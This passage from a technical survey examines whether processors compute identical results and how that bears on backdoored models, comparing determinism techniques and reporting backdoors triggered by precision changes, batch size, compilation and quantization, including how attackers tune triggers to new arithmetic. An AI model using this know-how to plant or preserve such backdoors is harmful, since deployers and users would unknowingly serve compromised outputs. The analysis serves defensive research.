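Zhu and colleagues argue that machines need not produce identical bits, because an answer changes only when the numerical error exceeds the margin between the top two candidates. Their argument is reasonable for an honestly trained model, but an attacker can make the margin smaller than whatever error remains.

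### Identical bits on different processors

At present, different processors mostly agree only when they share a design, and even that may not be enough. Among the 23 platforms that Loose and colleagues compared, Alibaba's Yitian-710 and Amazon's Graviton 4 both use cores from Arm's Neoverse family, but their results were close rather than identical. Apple's chips matched one another only when the computation ran on their CPUs, and people usually run language models on the chips' built-in GPUs.

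Adding numbers in a fixed order could in principle make any two processors agree. According to Zhu and colleagues, existing methods for fixing the order don't carry over between manufacturers or hardware generations, and they prevent software from using some modern hardware features. One difficulty is that the matrix circuits of different GPU generations group sums differently, and software can't change the grouping. A program could avoid these circuits and add numbers in a prescribed order, but it would lose much of the GPU's speed.

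Integer arithmetic is more promising for small classifiers, since integer sums are exact in any order. Three conditions have to hold:

1. No intermediate sum overflows or gets clipped, as happens on some x86 processors.
2. The scales are fixed in advance. When the software in *Same Text, Different Prediction* calculated a scale from each batch, changing the other texts in a batch of 256 changed about 3.7% of labels in one type of classifier. A fixed scale removed the effect.
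3. The steps between the sums also use integers, or floating-point operations that every target processor rounds identically. Many 8-bit models still do some steps in ordinary floating point.

The evidence for integer models comes mainly from ARM chips and phones, so it doesn't show that data-centre GPUs from two manufacturers would produce the same results. The coarse grid that Jia and Rinard proposed for verified networks would have the same advantage as integers, because every machine would recover the exact sum.

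The table compares the techniques. "Nearly" means that differences become rarer but can still occur.

| Technique | Same on repeated runs | Same at any batch size | Same on different processors | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed choice of kernels | Yes, if the kernels add in a fixed order | No | No | May miss the fastest kernel |
| Batch-invariant kernels | Yes | Yes | No | 24% to 62% more time in language-model tests |
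| Float32, including LayerCast | Yes, with fixed kernels | Nearly | Nearly | 4.2 to 13.1 times as long per token |
| HEAL | Yes, with fixed kernels | Nearly | Nearly | 70% to 120% more time per token |
| Integers throughout, fixed scales | Yes | Yes | Yes, if the three conditions hold | Possible loss of accuracy |

### Why the attack results seem to conflict

Several groups have tested changes in precision or batch size against backdoors, with very different results. The table below gives attack success rates and, for the second attack, how often the model gave the attacker's answer in ordinary execution.

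| Backdoor | Change | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| FloatDoor, invisible characters | bfloat16 to float32 | 100% | Below 1% |
| Trigger word and compilation, language model | Higher precision | 85.0% compiled, 10.9% ordinary | 77.1% compiled, 77.0% ordinary |
| Chosen photograph, built for float32 | float32 to mixed precision | Above 94% on most GPU pairs | About 25% for ViT, 20% for EfficientNet, 10% for ResNet |
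| Chosen photograph, built for a batch of one | Larger batches | Above 94% on most GPU pairs | Near 100%, 50%, 20% or 0%, depending on the deployment |

FloatDoor failed in float32 because its training used differences recorded in bfloat16. The differences in float32 are much smaller, and the layers had not been trained to enlarge them. Switching to float32 did not change scores on two standard benchmarks, but Loose and colleagues tested only one pair of GPUs, an H200 and an H100. As with pruning, they did not test the version that writes insecure code, which might become unsafe on both machines.

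After Wang and colleagues raised the precision, each of the seven models they tested responded to the trigger word with the attacker's answer at almost the same rate in both execution modes. A tester who knew the trigger word could therefore find the backdoor without compiling the model. But a deployer who raised the precision and did no further testing would still be serving a model that usually gave the attacker's answer when the trigger word was present.

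The photograph backdoor works in float32 because the attacker made its margin as small as the differences that remain between the two GPUs' float32 results. Mixed precision, like fine-tuning, usually moves the logits by more than that margin, and both GPUs then choose the same label. Some of the backdoors survived, probably because the two GPUs can also round differently in mixed precision.

Changing the batch size has a similar but less predictable effect. Möller and colleagues filled batches of various sizes with copies of the chosen photograph. The backdoor survived at some sizes, possibly because the GPU used the same kernels as for a single photograph, or kernels that rounded the sums in the same way. Randomly varying a server's batch size therefore won't reliably disable the backdoor.

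All these changes came after the attacker had finished the model. Changing the arithmetic can disrupt a trigger tuned to the old arithmetic, but an attacker who knows about the change can tune the trigger to the new arithmetic. Möller and colleagues built their backdoors separately for float32, float16 and bfloat16, and succeeded with all three. Nobody has tested a version of FloatDoor built for float32, and float32's smaller differences might be harder to enlarge across a whole language model. But Chen and colleagues enlarged float32 differences in image classifiers, so using float32 doesn't by itself rule out this kind of attack.

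This complicates the recommendation by Loose and colleagues that serving software should adopt defences such as LayerCast by default. Widespread use would stop existing bfloat16 attacks, but future attackers would then know which arithmetic to prepare for. Exact agreement between processors avoids this problem, because even an attacker who knows about it has no difference to enlarge.

### Triggers that remain when processors agree

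Even if all processors computed identical results, a backdoor triggered by quantization would still work, because quantization changes the weights themselves. Every processor would use the same rounded weights, and computing in float32 afterwards would not restore the original ones.

Compilation could also remain a trigger, because a compiled model could differ from the original even if two processors agreed on every result from each. To prevent this, the compiler would have to preserve the original program's exact rounding, giving up some of the rewrites that make compiled models fast. The large-batch attack on mixtures of experts would also remain, since it doesn't use rounding.

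For a quantized model, agreement between processors is useful only if the team tests the model after quantizing it. A team could convert its road-sign classifier to integers, run all its tests on the converted file and then deploy that same file. If the arithmetic meets the three conditions for integer models, the server will produce the same logits as the workstation.
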